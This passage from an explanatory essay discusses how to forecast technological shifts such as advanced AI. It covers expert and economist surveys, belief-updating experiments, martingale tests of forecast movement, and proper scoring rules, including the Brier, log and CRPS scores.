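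The main result also holds in a simpler comparison, where economists who thought rapid progress relatively likely had a median forecast of 3.3% growth if it happened, and the others had 3.5%. An economist's confidence that the shift is coming is therefore almost unrelated to how large they expect its effect to be. Forecasts of different consequences, however, are related. Economists who expected growth of at least 5% in the rapid scenario had a median participation forecast of 46.6% for 2050, compared with 58% for the rest. It would therefore be a mistake to combine conditional forecasts of growth and employment as if they were independent.

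### How the wording of a scenario affects the answers

The three scenarios first appeared in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Critics raised two objections to the panel's first report in late 2025.

One criticism was that respondents had to choose the best match from three scenarios, and even the slowest includes household robots and AI that does a competent assistant's work. No option described almost no progress. A member of the research team replied that "best match" includes worlds slower than the slow scenario and faster than the rapid one, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. This interpretation makes the probabilities meaningful, but "slow" then covers everything from stagnation to robots that make coffee, and a conditional growth forecast for such a wide category is hard to apply to any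 particular world.

The other objection was that the institute had asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, but had reported the average answers as probabilities. The two can differ widely. A person who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" and 70% "moderate" should answer 30% for "rapid", even though they think it has no chance of being the most popular choice. In December 2025 the institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

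Karger and colleagues more usefully asked how likely it was that most experts on a future panel would choose each scenario. Their 14% is therefore a real probability, but it is the probability of a vote result. They also showed participants the panel's earlier averages, including 22.3% for "rapid", which may have influenced the answers.

Both versions leave a practical problem for anyone using the conditional forecasts in 2030, because each scenario combines research, programming, creative work, independent action and robotics. If AI matches the rapid scenario in programming and research but only the slow one in robotics, the experts will have to choose one label, and the forecasts under that label will assume either too much progress in robotics or too little in programming and research. Many participants thought such a mixed result was likely. A forecaster can prepare by adding a fourth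 scenario with rapid progress in mental work and slow progress in robotics, or by making separate forecasts for a few single conditions that anyone can check.

### Narrower conditions

In a small pilot study that used conditions of that kind, METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 8 people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. The researchers asked them whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, and what would follow if it did.

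The measure of progress was *effective compute*, the extra computing power developers would have needed to match a newer model using older methods. It reflects better algorithms as well as bigger computers. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew as much in a two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

The experts' median probability for this was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, so the gap shrank from 12 points to 2.5. Assuming that AI scored highly on a benchmark of day-long research tasks changed the forecasts much less, because many participants already expected such scores by 2027.

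The experts' median barely moves from 20%, which is a little odd. It implies that they were already almost certain the condition would be met, or that they thought faster progress was nearly as likely without AI that can do research. But the medians of eight people's forecasts don't have to be consistent with each other, and METR treats the results as only suggestive.

The superforecasters and the experts did not converge on the consequences for society. They gave probabilities for four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The superforecasters' medians were below 0.5% for every event, and the experts' were above 18%. Both groups' estimates rose when they assumed that progress became three or even ten times as fast, but the gap remained.

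This fits the survey of economists, where people who accepted the same condition also disagreed about what it would lead to. But in both cases, people could interpret the condition differently. Here, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI could match people at most kinds of work, while the superforecasters were divided about that. Some of the disagreement about consequences was therefore about what the condition implied. If the condition had also stated what the AI could do, it would have separated these two kinds of disagreement.

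### Calculating the consequences from a model

Forecasters can also state their assumptions and calculate the consequences, instead of asking people to estimate them. Korinek, Jones and colleagues did this with a model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published in September 2026 through the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. They assign no probabilities to their three scenarios and say the scenarios are not predictions.

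The effect on GDP depends mainly on the product of three assumptions: the share of work that AI can affect, the share of that work in which people use it, and the productivity gain when they do. The growth rates in the last row follow from the GDP figures and the model's assumption of 2% annual growth without AI.

| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
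| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each task | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Average annual growth, 2025–2029 | 2.3% | 3.6% | 7.8% |

Each of the three assumptions differs by at most a factor of four between the modest and extreme scenarios, but the effect on GDP differs by a factor of 20. People who disagree moderately about each assumption can therefore make very different forecasts of the effect on GDP.

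In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year by 2030 but averages 7.8% over five years, since most of the acceleration comes after 2027. The economists' five-year average is 3.3%, and even the top of their pooled range for rapid progress is below 7.8%. The labour market differs even more. Almost one in five cognitive workers (management, professional, sales and office workers) is unemployed in the extreme scenario, whereas the economists expect an overall unemployment rate of 6% with rapid progress.

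More capable AI doesn't explain the difference, because the extreme scenario leaves out advances in robotics, while the economists' rapid scenario includes robots that can work in any home or factory.

The amount of AI use explains only part of the difference. The economists' median forecast is that, with rapid progress, AI will assist 24% of work hours in 2030, not much less than the 30% of all work in the extreme scenario. But growth of 3.3% instead of 2% would leave GDP only about 6.5% higher after five years. To get that result from the model with AI in 24% of work, each task would have to gain roughly 20–25%, less than in the *modest* scenario.

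The comparison is rough, because hours aren't the same as tasks and work that AI does alone takes up no human hours. The economists also expected other things to slow growth. Even so, the comparison suggests that the main difference is how much people gain from each use of AI, rather than how often they use it. The extreme scenario also assumes that 90% of AI use replaces workers instead of assisting them, compared with half in the modest one. This gap accounts for much of the difference in unemployment.

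The model leaves out financial crises, falls in demand when people lose their jobs, and much of the feedback by which AI could speed up AI research. It also assumes that investors will supply new capital more readily than five years of saving at past rates would allow. Korinek and colleagues justify this by noting that data centres take only a year or two to build and that their builders can raise money worldwide, but many of the economists in the survey saw data centres as a bottleneck.

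Asking people about their assumptions can also produce a different forecast from asking them about the result directly. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do various tasks, how widely people would use it and how much they would gain. When they put the median answers into the model, GDP in 2030 was about 8% higher than without AI, or growth of around 3.6% a year. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly about growth, the median forecast was 2.4%. The samples and dates differ, but most people have probably never worked out what their views about AI imply for GDP.

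Forecasters can estimate growth directly and also calculate it from their assumptions. If the direct forecast is 2.4% and the calculated one is 3.6%, they can look for the assumption that explains the difference, such as a productivity gain that seemed plausible alone but not when multiplied across the economy. If they record their assumptions with the final numbers, they can start checking them early, because surveys will show how much work people do with AI well before anyone can calculate average growth for the whole period.

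## How far and how often to revise

As surveys and statistics about a shift's effects come in, a forecaster has to decide how much to revise the forecast for each one. Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision if the forecaster knows the likelihoods, but most people revise by intuition, and experiments show that their errors follow a pattern.

### Experiments on detecting a change

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, used coloured balls to study how people revise their estimates. A computer drew balls from a bin that was mostly red, and before each draw it might switch permanently to a bin that was mostly blue. Participants knew the chance of a switch and the mix of colours in each bin. In two of the three experiments, they estimated after each ball the probability that the computer had already switched.

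They therefore had everything they needed to calculate the right answer. Let p be the probability, before the draw, that the computer has already switched, and q the chance of a switch at each draw. Let d be how many times likelier a blue ball is from the blue bin than from the red one. After a blue ball, the odds that the computer has switched are

d × (p + (1 − p)q) / ((1 − p)(1 − q))

Suppose the first two balls are blue. The probability that the computer has switched is 0.17 if the bins are 60% and 40% blue and the chance of a switch is 5%, but 0.92 if the bins are 90% and 10% blue and the chance of a switch is 10%.

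People's answers varied much less than this between settings. In the first experiment, 40 participants underreacted to blue balls in 11 of 12 settings, and they underreacted most where the balls were most informative and switches most common. In that setting, the calculated rise after a blue ball was typically 23 percentage points, but participants raised their estimates by only 12.

Carelessness could explain some of this, because when the right answer is close to 1, nearly all wrong answers are too low. So in the second experiment, Massey and Wu chose sequences for which the right answer after six balls was always about 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6. The pattern remained, and this time participants clearly overreacted when the balls were uninformative and switches were rare.

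In the third experiment, 50 participants only had to predict the colour of the next ball. They should have switched to predicting blue at the same probability of a switch in every setting. But with informative balls and frequent switches, they waited until that probability was 0.90 on average, and with uninformative balls and rare switches, they predicted blue at 0.11. Massey and Wu call this *system neglect*: people respond mainly to the signal and too little to how reliable it is and how often things change.

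Practice helps only a little. Li, Massey and Wu (2025), in *Learning to detect change*, gave each of 240 students 20 rounds in a single setting, with feedback after every round. The students earned about 15% less than they would have with perfect calculation, and system neglect was still clear in the last four rounds. They learnt most when the balls were highly informative and when the best response in one round also worked well in others. Someone forecasting the effects of a new technology gets far fewer chances to practise and may wait years for feedback.

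In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Wang, Wu and Wu (2025) repeated the task with 30 people in a brain scanner and measured how much they neglected the chance of a switch and the reliability of the balls. When the chance of a switch rose from 1% to 10%, participants behaved as if it had risen only from 3.7% to 6.5%. How badly a person misjudged one factor was unrelated to how badly they misjudged the other, and different brain networks tracked the two. The journal's reviewers noted that other mechanisms could produce the same behaviour, such as people drifting towards the average setting in the experiment.

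### After the change is confirmed

These experiments test whether people can detect a change, not how well they forecast the consequences of a change that everyone accepts. Once a shift is confirmed, the chance of that shift no longer matters, but the reliability of each new piece of evidence still does.

Some evidence suggests that people go on neglecting reliability. Wang and colleagues ran a control experiment in which the bin never changed and participants only had to work out which bin it was. Participants again distinguished too little between reliable and unreliable balls. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people infer too much from weak signals and too little from strong ones, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets.

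Forecasters will probably make too much of a striking anecdote and too little of a large, careful survey. In the taxi example, a forecaster who considers only the city's result will revise by the same amount whether the ministry picked the city at random or let the developers' trade association choose it. Writing down the likelihoods before looking at the result should help, because it forces the forecaster to ask how the evidence came about.

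Forecasters also sometimes refuse to revise. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) describes how people defend a failed prediction by saying that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually. Both defences come from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on political experts.

Either may be true. Online retailing did reach the size that Booz Allen & Hamilton had forecast for the mid-1990s, only much later. But a missed date should still lower the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI will ever double output per worker in some industry, and a 60% chance that, if it does, this will happen by the end of 2027. If 2027 ends without it, the probability that it will still come is

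0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 0.29

The forecaster can still say that the prediction was just early, but with a probability of 29% instead of 50%. A forecaster who wants credit for a near miss can check whether they would also mark down a success that almost didn't happen.

### Small and frequent revisions

The best evidence from real forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence agency between 2011 and 2015. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed 515 of the project's forecasters and 481 questions about world events. It measured how each person revised on a random half of their questions and how accurate they were on the other half.

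Forecasters who made small, frequent revisions had an average Brier score of 0.29, compared with 0.43 for those who made large, rare ones. The tournament scored forecasts from 0 to 2, where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.5. Superforecasters made about five forecasts per question and moved by 11 percentage points at a time, while the main group made two and moved by 20 points.

The data don't support advising forecasters to make smaller revisions. People who made small revisions did well mostly because their first forecasts were better, so they had less to correct. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts with revisions 30% smaller, the scores got about 4% worse. Making the revisions 20–30% larger improved the scores, but by only 0.3%.

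Frequent revision itself seems to help. Frequent revisers started out no more accurate than others, but their final forecasts were much better. They also followed more news links and logged in more often. Re-entering an old forecast didn't have the same benefit, and people who did it a lot were slightly less accurate.

Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not apply where large shifts are common, or in fields such as drug trials, where news is rare but highly informative. Confirmation of a technological shift can be news of that kind. In the taxi example, the ministry's figures lowered the probability that the ride-hailing apps would win from 0.72 to 0.30. The forecaster should make that revision at once, because someone who spread it over six months to look steady would know in advance which way every revision would go.

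### A test for too much movement

A rational forecast shouldn't drift in a direction the forecaster can predict. If you expect your forecast to average 0.6 next month, it should be 0.6 today. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn this into a test that anyone can apply without knowing what evidence the forecaster saw. Let π be the forecast now and π′ the next one. Movement is the squared change, (π′ − π)², and uncertainty is π(1 − π), which is largest at 0.5 and zero when the forecaster is certain. Some algebra shows that

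movement − fall in uncertainty = (2π − 1)(π − π′)

If the forecast is a martingale, π′ equals π on average, so the right-hand side averages zero and expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. For a question that ends in a definite yes or no, total movement should average π(1 − π), where π is the first forecast.

For example, suppose a driverless taxi firm must pass four quarterly safety reviews to keep its licence, and has an 80% chance of passing each one. The chance of passing all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, and it rises with each review the firm passes. Augenblick and Rabin have a similar example, about a politician who must avoid gaffes until election day.

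| Result | Probability | Forecasts | Total movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the first review | 0.20 | 0.41, 0 | 0.168 |
| Fails the second | 0.16 | 0.41, 0.51, 0 | 0.273 |
| Fails the third | 0.13 | 0.41, 0.51, 0.64, 0 | 0.436 |
| Fails the fourth | 0.10 | 0.41, 0.51, 0.64, 0.80, 0 | 0.692 |
| Passes all four | 0.41 | 0.41, 0.51, 0.64, 0.80, 1 | 0.092 |

The probability-weighted average of the totals is 0.242, which equals the initial uncertainty, 0.41 × 0.59. In the last row, the forecast rises at four consecutive steps. This is rational because at each step a small rise is likely and a large fall is unlikely, so the expected change is zero.

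Another forecaster might also react to rumours between reviews, moving the forecast up or down by 0.1 and then back. Each round trip adds 0.02 to the movement and leaves the uncertainty unchanged. Ten round trips bring the expected total movement to 0.44, almost twice what it should be.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters from the same tournament and found that the forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. They found about the right amount of movement in prices on a large sports betting exchange, after removing very rapid fluctuations.

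Too much movement can be consistent with the finding that slightly larger revisions would have improved the final forecasts. People who start with a poor estimate have to move a long way to correct it, and may still stop too soon.

The test has little power on a single question. For a forecast that starts at 0.5, total movement would have to exceed about 2, equivalent to two complete swings between 0 and 1, before anyone could reject rationality at the usual 5% level. Too little movement on one question proves nothing, since the evidence may have arrived in many tiny pieces. The test also can't show that a forecast is good, because someone who ignores half the evidence but revises correctly on the rest will pass.

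### Predictable revisions and dramatic events

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the martingale rule to AI in a 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*. Some people accept the arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous but expect to take them seriously only when they see such systems for themselves. Carlsmith argued that if they can predict becoming more worried, they should be more worried already.

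A forecaster's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose they put the risk of a disaster at 5% but think there is an even chance that the next generation of AI will move their estimate to 30%. Even if the estimate otherwise falls to zero, the average is 15%, so 5% is too low. They must either raise today's estimate or lower the chance or size of the increase they expect.

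Scott Alexander's *Against Learning From Dramatic Events*, a 2024 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that people who already had a sensible estimate of how often a given kind of disaster happens shouldn't change it much when one occurs.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly chance of a serious accident is either 10% or 30%, and considers the two equally likely. The forecast for the coming year is 20%. If an accident happens, the higher rate becomes three times as likely as the lower one, and the forecast for the following year rises to 25%. If there is no accident, it falls to 18.75%. The average of the two revised forecasts, weighted by the probability of each, is 20%, as the martingale rule requires.

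Carlsmith and Alexander therefore agree that forecasters should account for foreseeable events beforehand, which raises the estimate early and leaves less to revise when one happens. But the advice to revise only a little depends on having done this. If a forecaster thought there was a 90% chance that the yearly accident rate was 1% and a 10% chance that it was 30%, an accident should raise the forecast from about 4% to 23%. The size of the revision depends on how well the event distinguishes between the possible rates, and how shocking it is is a poor measure of that.

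### Two records of repeated forecasts

Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered the same question about AI's impact in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. They gave probabilities that AI would reach each level of a ten-level scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, by 2040. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 is comparable to electricity, and level 9 is comparable to agriculture. Every group's expectations rose between the two surveys (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

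| Group | Mean level, summer 2025 | Mean level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

These rises don't show that the earlier forecasts were irrational. The panellists had all seen the same nine months of AI news, so a rise in their average is closer to one observation than to hundreds. If the superforecasters' average kept rising from survey to survey, we would have more reason to think they could have predicted the rises.

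The movement test must be adapted here because these figures are averages on a scale, not probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of averages, however erratic, could be rational if the forecaster's uncertainty is unknown. When it is known, the averages can be tested, because a rational forecaster's expected squared change in the average must equal the expected fall in the variance. In spring 2026 the experts gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, which implies a variance of at least 1.2, though part of that is disagreement between experts. Their average rose by 0.20, and the square of that rise is 0.04, which is much smaller than the variance.

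Individual forecasts changed much more than the averages. The institute reports that 15% of panellists moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one, so the average squared change per person was at least 0.26. If these revisions were rational, the variance of the typical panellist's forecast should have fallen by a similar amount, which is a lot for nine months when 2040 is still so far away. This could be checked against the panellists' full answers. Some of the movement is probably noise, since few people remember exactly what they said nine months earlier.

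The same survey included a question about METR's *80% time horizon*, the length of software task that an AI model completes four times out of five, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Measured in doublings, that was almost 90% of the growth the median expert had expected by the end of the year.

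One fast result calls for a large revision, but it can't show that the panel was badly calibrated, since results should beat a median forecast half the time. Suppose an expert had put 40% of their probability below 3.1 hours and 50% below 3.4. The record can't go down, so a result of 3.1 hours rules out the first 40%, and the chance that the record ends the year below 3.4 hours falls from 50% to 17%. The new median is the old 70th percentile. This is the smallest justified revision, because an early jump also suggests that progress is faster than expected.

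The other record comes from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, which regularly updates its forecasts of when AI will reach milestones such as automating programming. It published updates in December 2025, April 2026 (subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!") and August 2026.

We should expect revisions in both directions if nobody can predict the next one. A forecaster who always moved the date the same way would look worse. But someone who overreacts to every new model will also revise in both directions, so the record could reflect either good judgment or overreaction. To tell which, we would need to know how large the revisions were and how uncertain the forecasters were each time.

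A median date can also drift predictably without the forecaster making a mistake. Suppose a milestone that hasn't yet arrived has a 20% chance of arriving in any given year. The median date is then always about 3.1 years away, so each year without the milestone pushes it back by a year. There is an 80% chance that this will happen next year, but the forecast is still sound because there is also a 20% chance that the milestone arrives and the forecast jumps to certainty. The probability of arrival *by a fixed date* has no such drift, so it is better to record.

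Some of the group's revisions also came from changes in its methods. The December update introduced an improved model, and the August one added estimates based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. A better model is a good reason to change a forecast, but readers learn from such a change about the old model's faults and little about recent events in AI. Forecasters can make their records easier to judge by stating how much of each revision came from new evidence and how much from new methods.

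Even a perfect record of this kind would take a long time to test. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using their main test only when the total movement across all questions, measured as the sum of squared revisions, is at least 3. Four revisions of 20 percentage points each add 0.16 to that total, so a group that revised that much on every question would need about 19 questions before it could use the test to check whether it was revising too much.

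## Scoring the shift and its consequences separately

A forecaster can pass the movement test and still make poor forecasts, so a grader eventually has to compare the forecasts with the results. A single score for both the shift and its consequences can hide a large error in either.

### Proper scoring rules

Suppose a forecaster believes a shift has a 70% chance of happening. The grader's penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the shift happens and 0 if it doesn't. Stating 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Stating 1 gives an expected penalty of 0.3, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating.

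Squaring the distance, which gives the Brier score, solves this. The expected penalty for stating q becomes 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which is smallest when q is 0.7. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Glenn Brier's 1950 paper was the first attempt to find a score that a dishonest forecaster couldn't "play". A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe, and *strictly proper* if every other statement has a worse expected score.

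The log score is also strictly proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who says 0.7 gets −0.36 if the shift happens and −1.20 if it doesn't, and a score closer to zero is better. (Many papers reverse the sign.)

Counting how often a forecast falls on the right side of 50% is a weaker method. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) lists this "zero-one score" as proper but not strictly proper. Someone who believes the probability is 0.6 gets the same score by reporting 0.99, so a hit rate can't distinguish a careful forecaster from an overconfident one.

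Proper scoring rules such as the Brier score and the log score favour a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, but real forecasters don't know them. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even after an unlimited number of questions. The Brier and log scores differ most on confident errors. If a forecaster gives a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.10 to something that happens, the Brier penalty rises from 0.81 to 0.98, while the log penalty doubles from 2.3 to 4.6. A grader should therefore choose the rule before seeing any results.

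### Splitting the log score

The probability that the shift S and the outcome X both happen is P(S) × P(X|S). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln P(S and X) = ln P(S) + ln P(X|S)

The log score for the whole forecast is therefore the score for the shift plus the score for the consequence. Suppose Ana and Ben make the forecasts below, and then S and X both happen.

| | P(S) | P(X given S) | Score for the shift | Score for the consequence | Total |
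|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.22 | −2.30 | −2.53 |
| Ben | 0.3 | 0.5 | −1.20 | −0.69 | −1.90 |

Ben scores better overall. Ana gave the shift 2.7 times the probability that he did, but he gave the consequence five times the probability that she did.

If the shift had happened without the consequence, Ana would have won easily, −0.33 to Ben's −1.90. If the shift hadn't happened, the consequence wouldn't have been scored, and Ben would have won on the shift alone, −0.36 to Ana's −1.61.

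Two forecasters can also get the same total by making opposite errors. One who gives the shift a probability of 0.8 and the consequence 0.25 gets a total of −1.61, and so does one who gives the shift 0.25 and the consequence 0.8. Anyone who wants advice about the consequences of the next shift would much prefer the second forecaster, but couldn't tell the two apart from their totals.

The score can be split across any number of steps. In the earlier example, the forecast gave a probability of 0.6 to wide adoption and 0.5 to an effect on jobs given adoption. If both happen, the total score is −1.20, whether the grader scores adoption and jobs separately or scores only the combination. A grader can therefore add a step to find out where a forecast went wrong without changing the total.

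### Why the Brier score doesn't split

Suppose instead that Ana gives the shift a probability of 0.9 and the consequence, given the shift, 0.1, while Ben gives 0.3 for each. Both then give S and X together a probability of 0.09. If both events happen, Ana and Ben have the same total log score, −2.41, and the same Brier score for the combination, (1 − 0.09)² = 0.83. But their separate Brier scores add up to 0.82 for Ana and 0.98 for Ben, so the separate Brier scores don't always add up to the Brier score for the combination.

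The grader could instead give one Brier score to the full set of possibilities (no shift, a shift with the outcome, and a shift without it) by adding the squared errors for all three. Ana then scores 1.49 and Ben 1.36, so Ben does better, although he did worse when the grader added the separate scores. Ana scores worse here because she put 0.81 on a shift without the outcome, while Ben divided his probability more evenly between the two possibilities that did not happen.

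The log score depends only on the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that happened, so how Ana and Ben divided the rest doesn't affect their scores. Waghmare and Ziegel note that it is the only differentiable proper scoring rule with this property.

A grader who prefers the Brier score can still use it for each part. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, show that adding proper scores for separate and conditional forecasts gives a score that is also proper, so Ana and Ben would have no reason to misstate either number. But the sum is a different rule from the Brier score for the combination, and the grader has to decide how much weight to give each part.

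The same difference affects prediction markets. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes a market in which anyone can replace the current forecast and receive the new forecast's score minus the old one's. Suppose the market gives S a probability of 0.5, and X a probability of 0.5 if S happens. A trader who knows only about X raises P(X|S) to 0.8 through a bet that puts no money at stake if S doesn't happen.

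With the log score, P(S) stays at 0.5. With the quadratic score, another form of the Brier score, the same bet lowers P(S) to about 0.47, although the trader expressed no opinion about S. Hanson proves that, with three or more possibilities, only the log score avoids this side effect. With the log score, an economist can therefore correct a market's forecast of a technology's effect on wages without changing the engineers' forecast of whether the technology will work.

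### The forecaster's dilemma

After a dramatic event, people look for the forecasters who predicted it. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, collect headlines about the 2008 financial crisis, such as "Dr. Doom" and "He told us so". They argue that judging forecasters only after such events favours anyone who always predicts disaster.

Suppose two of ten candidate shifts happen. An enthusiast gave each of the ten a probability of 0.9, while a calibrated forecaster gave each 0.2.

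| Average Brier score | Enthusiast (0.9) | Calibrated forecaster (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| The two shifts that happened | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| All ten candidates | 0.65 | 0.16 |

The enthusiast looks almost perfect on the two shifts that happened, but does far worse on all ten and would have scored better by forecasting 0.5 every time (0.25). The calibrated forecaster's 0.16 comes entirely from the difficulty of the questions, since someone who knows only that two in ten will happen can't score better. The enthusiast's extra 0.49 is the penalty for poor calibration, (0.9 − 0.2)².

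If the grader counts only the shifts that happen, a forecaster who gives a shift probability q expects a penalty of P(S) × (1 − q)². This is smallest at q = 1, whatever the forecaster believes, so selecting cases by their result makes the normally proper Brier score improper. More generally, Lerch and colleagues explain that if a grader weights some results more than others, the best strategy is to multiply each believed probability by that result's weight and rescale the products to sum to 1.

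They also show the effect in a simulation of 10,000 numbers, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger random part. The "perfect" forecaster forecasts the predictable part, and the "extremist" adds 2.5 to it. Over all the numbers, the average squared error is 0.67 for the perfect forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. Over the largest 5% of the numbers, the extremist has the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12.

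The problem is worst when events are hard to predict. In the same simulation, the perfect forecaster beats the extremist even on the largest numbers if the predictable part is big enough. Technological shifts are hard to predict, so we should expect many of the people famous for foreseeing one to be enthusiasts who predicted many others. The remedy is to find all their forecasts from the same period.

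### When it is right to grade only the shifts that happened

Scoring P(X|S) only where S happened is sound, because the forecaster made no claim about what would follow otherwise. The expected penalty is P(S) multiplied by the expected penalty given S. The forecast of X given S doesn't affect whether S happens, so the forecaster's best strategy is to state P(X|S) honestly.

*Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) applies a proper score to the conditional forecast when the condition holds and records 0 when it doesn't. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) builds proper scores from conditional forecasts in the same way.

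The grader should score P(S) for all ten candidate shifts but P(X|S) only for the two that happened. The other eight conditional forecasts are never graded, even if they were unreasonable. The grader should score an unconditional forecast of X in all ten cases, because it covers the possibility that S doesn't happen.

This works only if the forecasters knew the condition beforehand. As with reference classes, a condition chosen afterwards may already include some of the consequences. The dilemma also returns if the grader picks the most dramatic consequences. Someone who always predicts mass unemployment will look good if the grader scores only shifts that destroyed many jobs.

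Even when conditional grading is sound, it gives forecasters little reason to think hard about P(X|S) if they consider S unlikely. A forecaster who gives S a probability of 5% expects that forecast to be scored only one time in twenty. The grader can compensate by giving all the conditional forecasts a larger fixed weight, which keeps the score proper as long as the weight doesn't depend on the result.

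### Scores for quantities

Many consequences are quantities, such as a price or a number of users. The usual score for a forecast of a quantity is the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS). It takes every possible threshold, finds the Brier score for the forecast that the result will be at or below it, and adds them all up:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here y is the result, F(z) is the forecast probability of a result no higher than z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the result is no higher than z and 0 otherwise. An equivalent formula is easier to calculate by hand:

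CRPS = (average distance between the forecast and the result) − ½ × (average distance between two random draws from the forecast)

Lower is better, and if the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is just the size of the error.

Suppose driverless taxis make 25 million trips in a country this year, and two people forecast the number of trips they will make in the year five years from now. The cautious forecaster gives equal chances to 50 million and 200 million. The bold forecaster gives equal chances to 800 million and 1,600 million. The actual number turns out to be 400 million.

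The cautious forecaster's average distance from the result is (350 + 200)/2 = 275. Two random draws from that forecast differ by 150 half the time and match otherwise, so their average difference is 75. The CRPS is the average distance minus half that difference, or 275 − 37.5 = 237.5. The same calculation for the bold forecaster gives 800 − 200 = 600.

| | Cautious | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast (equal chances) | 50 or 200 million | 800 or 1,600 million |
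| CRPS in millions of trips | 237.5 | 600 |
| CRPS in doublings | 1.5 | 1.25 |

The last row scores the same forecasts on a logarithmic scale. The cautious forecaster was one or three doublings too low and the bold one was one or two doublings too high, so the bold forecaster scores better. On the ordinary scale, even a forecast of zero trips would beat the bold forecaster, with a CRPS of 400, because a forecast can be too low by at most the result itself but too high by any amount.

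*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument about epidemics, which also grow exponentially. Underestimating the growth rate by ε over a period t produces a forecast error exp(−εt) times as large as overestimating it by the same amount. If the growth rate is off by 0.2 a year for five years, the ratio is 0.37. On a logarithmic scale the two errors count equally, and the score measures how well the forecaster predicted the growth rate.

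They tested this on forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in Europe from 2021 and 2022. On the ordinary scale, models scored worst when they missed a peak and predicted that cases would keep rising. The logarithmic scale gave more weight to missing the start of a wave, when the numbers were still small. The models' ranking by average score changed considerably between the two scales, but a combination of all the models came first on both.

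Bosse and colleagues recommend using the logarithmic scale alongside the ordinary one. An electricity company planning chargers for the taxis cares about the number of trips, so the ordinary scale suits it. Someone who wants to know which forecaster understood the market's growth should use the logarithmic scale. The grader has to take the logarithm of the forecasts and the result before scoring them, because taking the logarithm of the CRPS itself makes the score improper. If zeros are possible, the grader can first add a small constant, such as 1, to each value.

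Changing the scale doesn't affect how forecasters compare under the log score, because it moves all their scores by the same amount. But the log score requires a complete probability curve for a quantity, and many forecasters give only a few percentiles. It also heavily penalizes a single very confident mistake.

### Extreme outcomes and linked quantities

A grader who cares mainly about extreme results can use the *threshold-weighted* CRPS, which counts only the thresholds in the range of interest. If that range is above 1,000 million trips, the grader can get the same score by replacing every lower number in the forecasts and the result with 1,000 million, then calculating the ordinary CRPS.

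If the result is 400 million, the cautious forecaster gets a penalty of 0 and the bold one gets 150 for a false alarm. If the result had been 2,000 million, the penalties would have been 1,000 and 550. Penalizing false alarms keeps this score proper. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the score put the perfect forecaster back ahead of the extremist.

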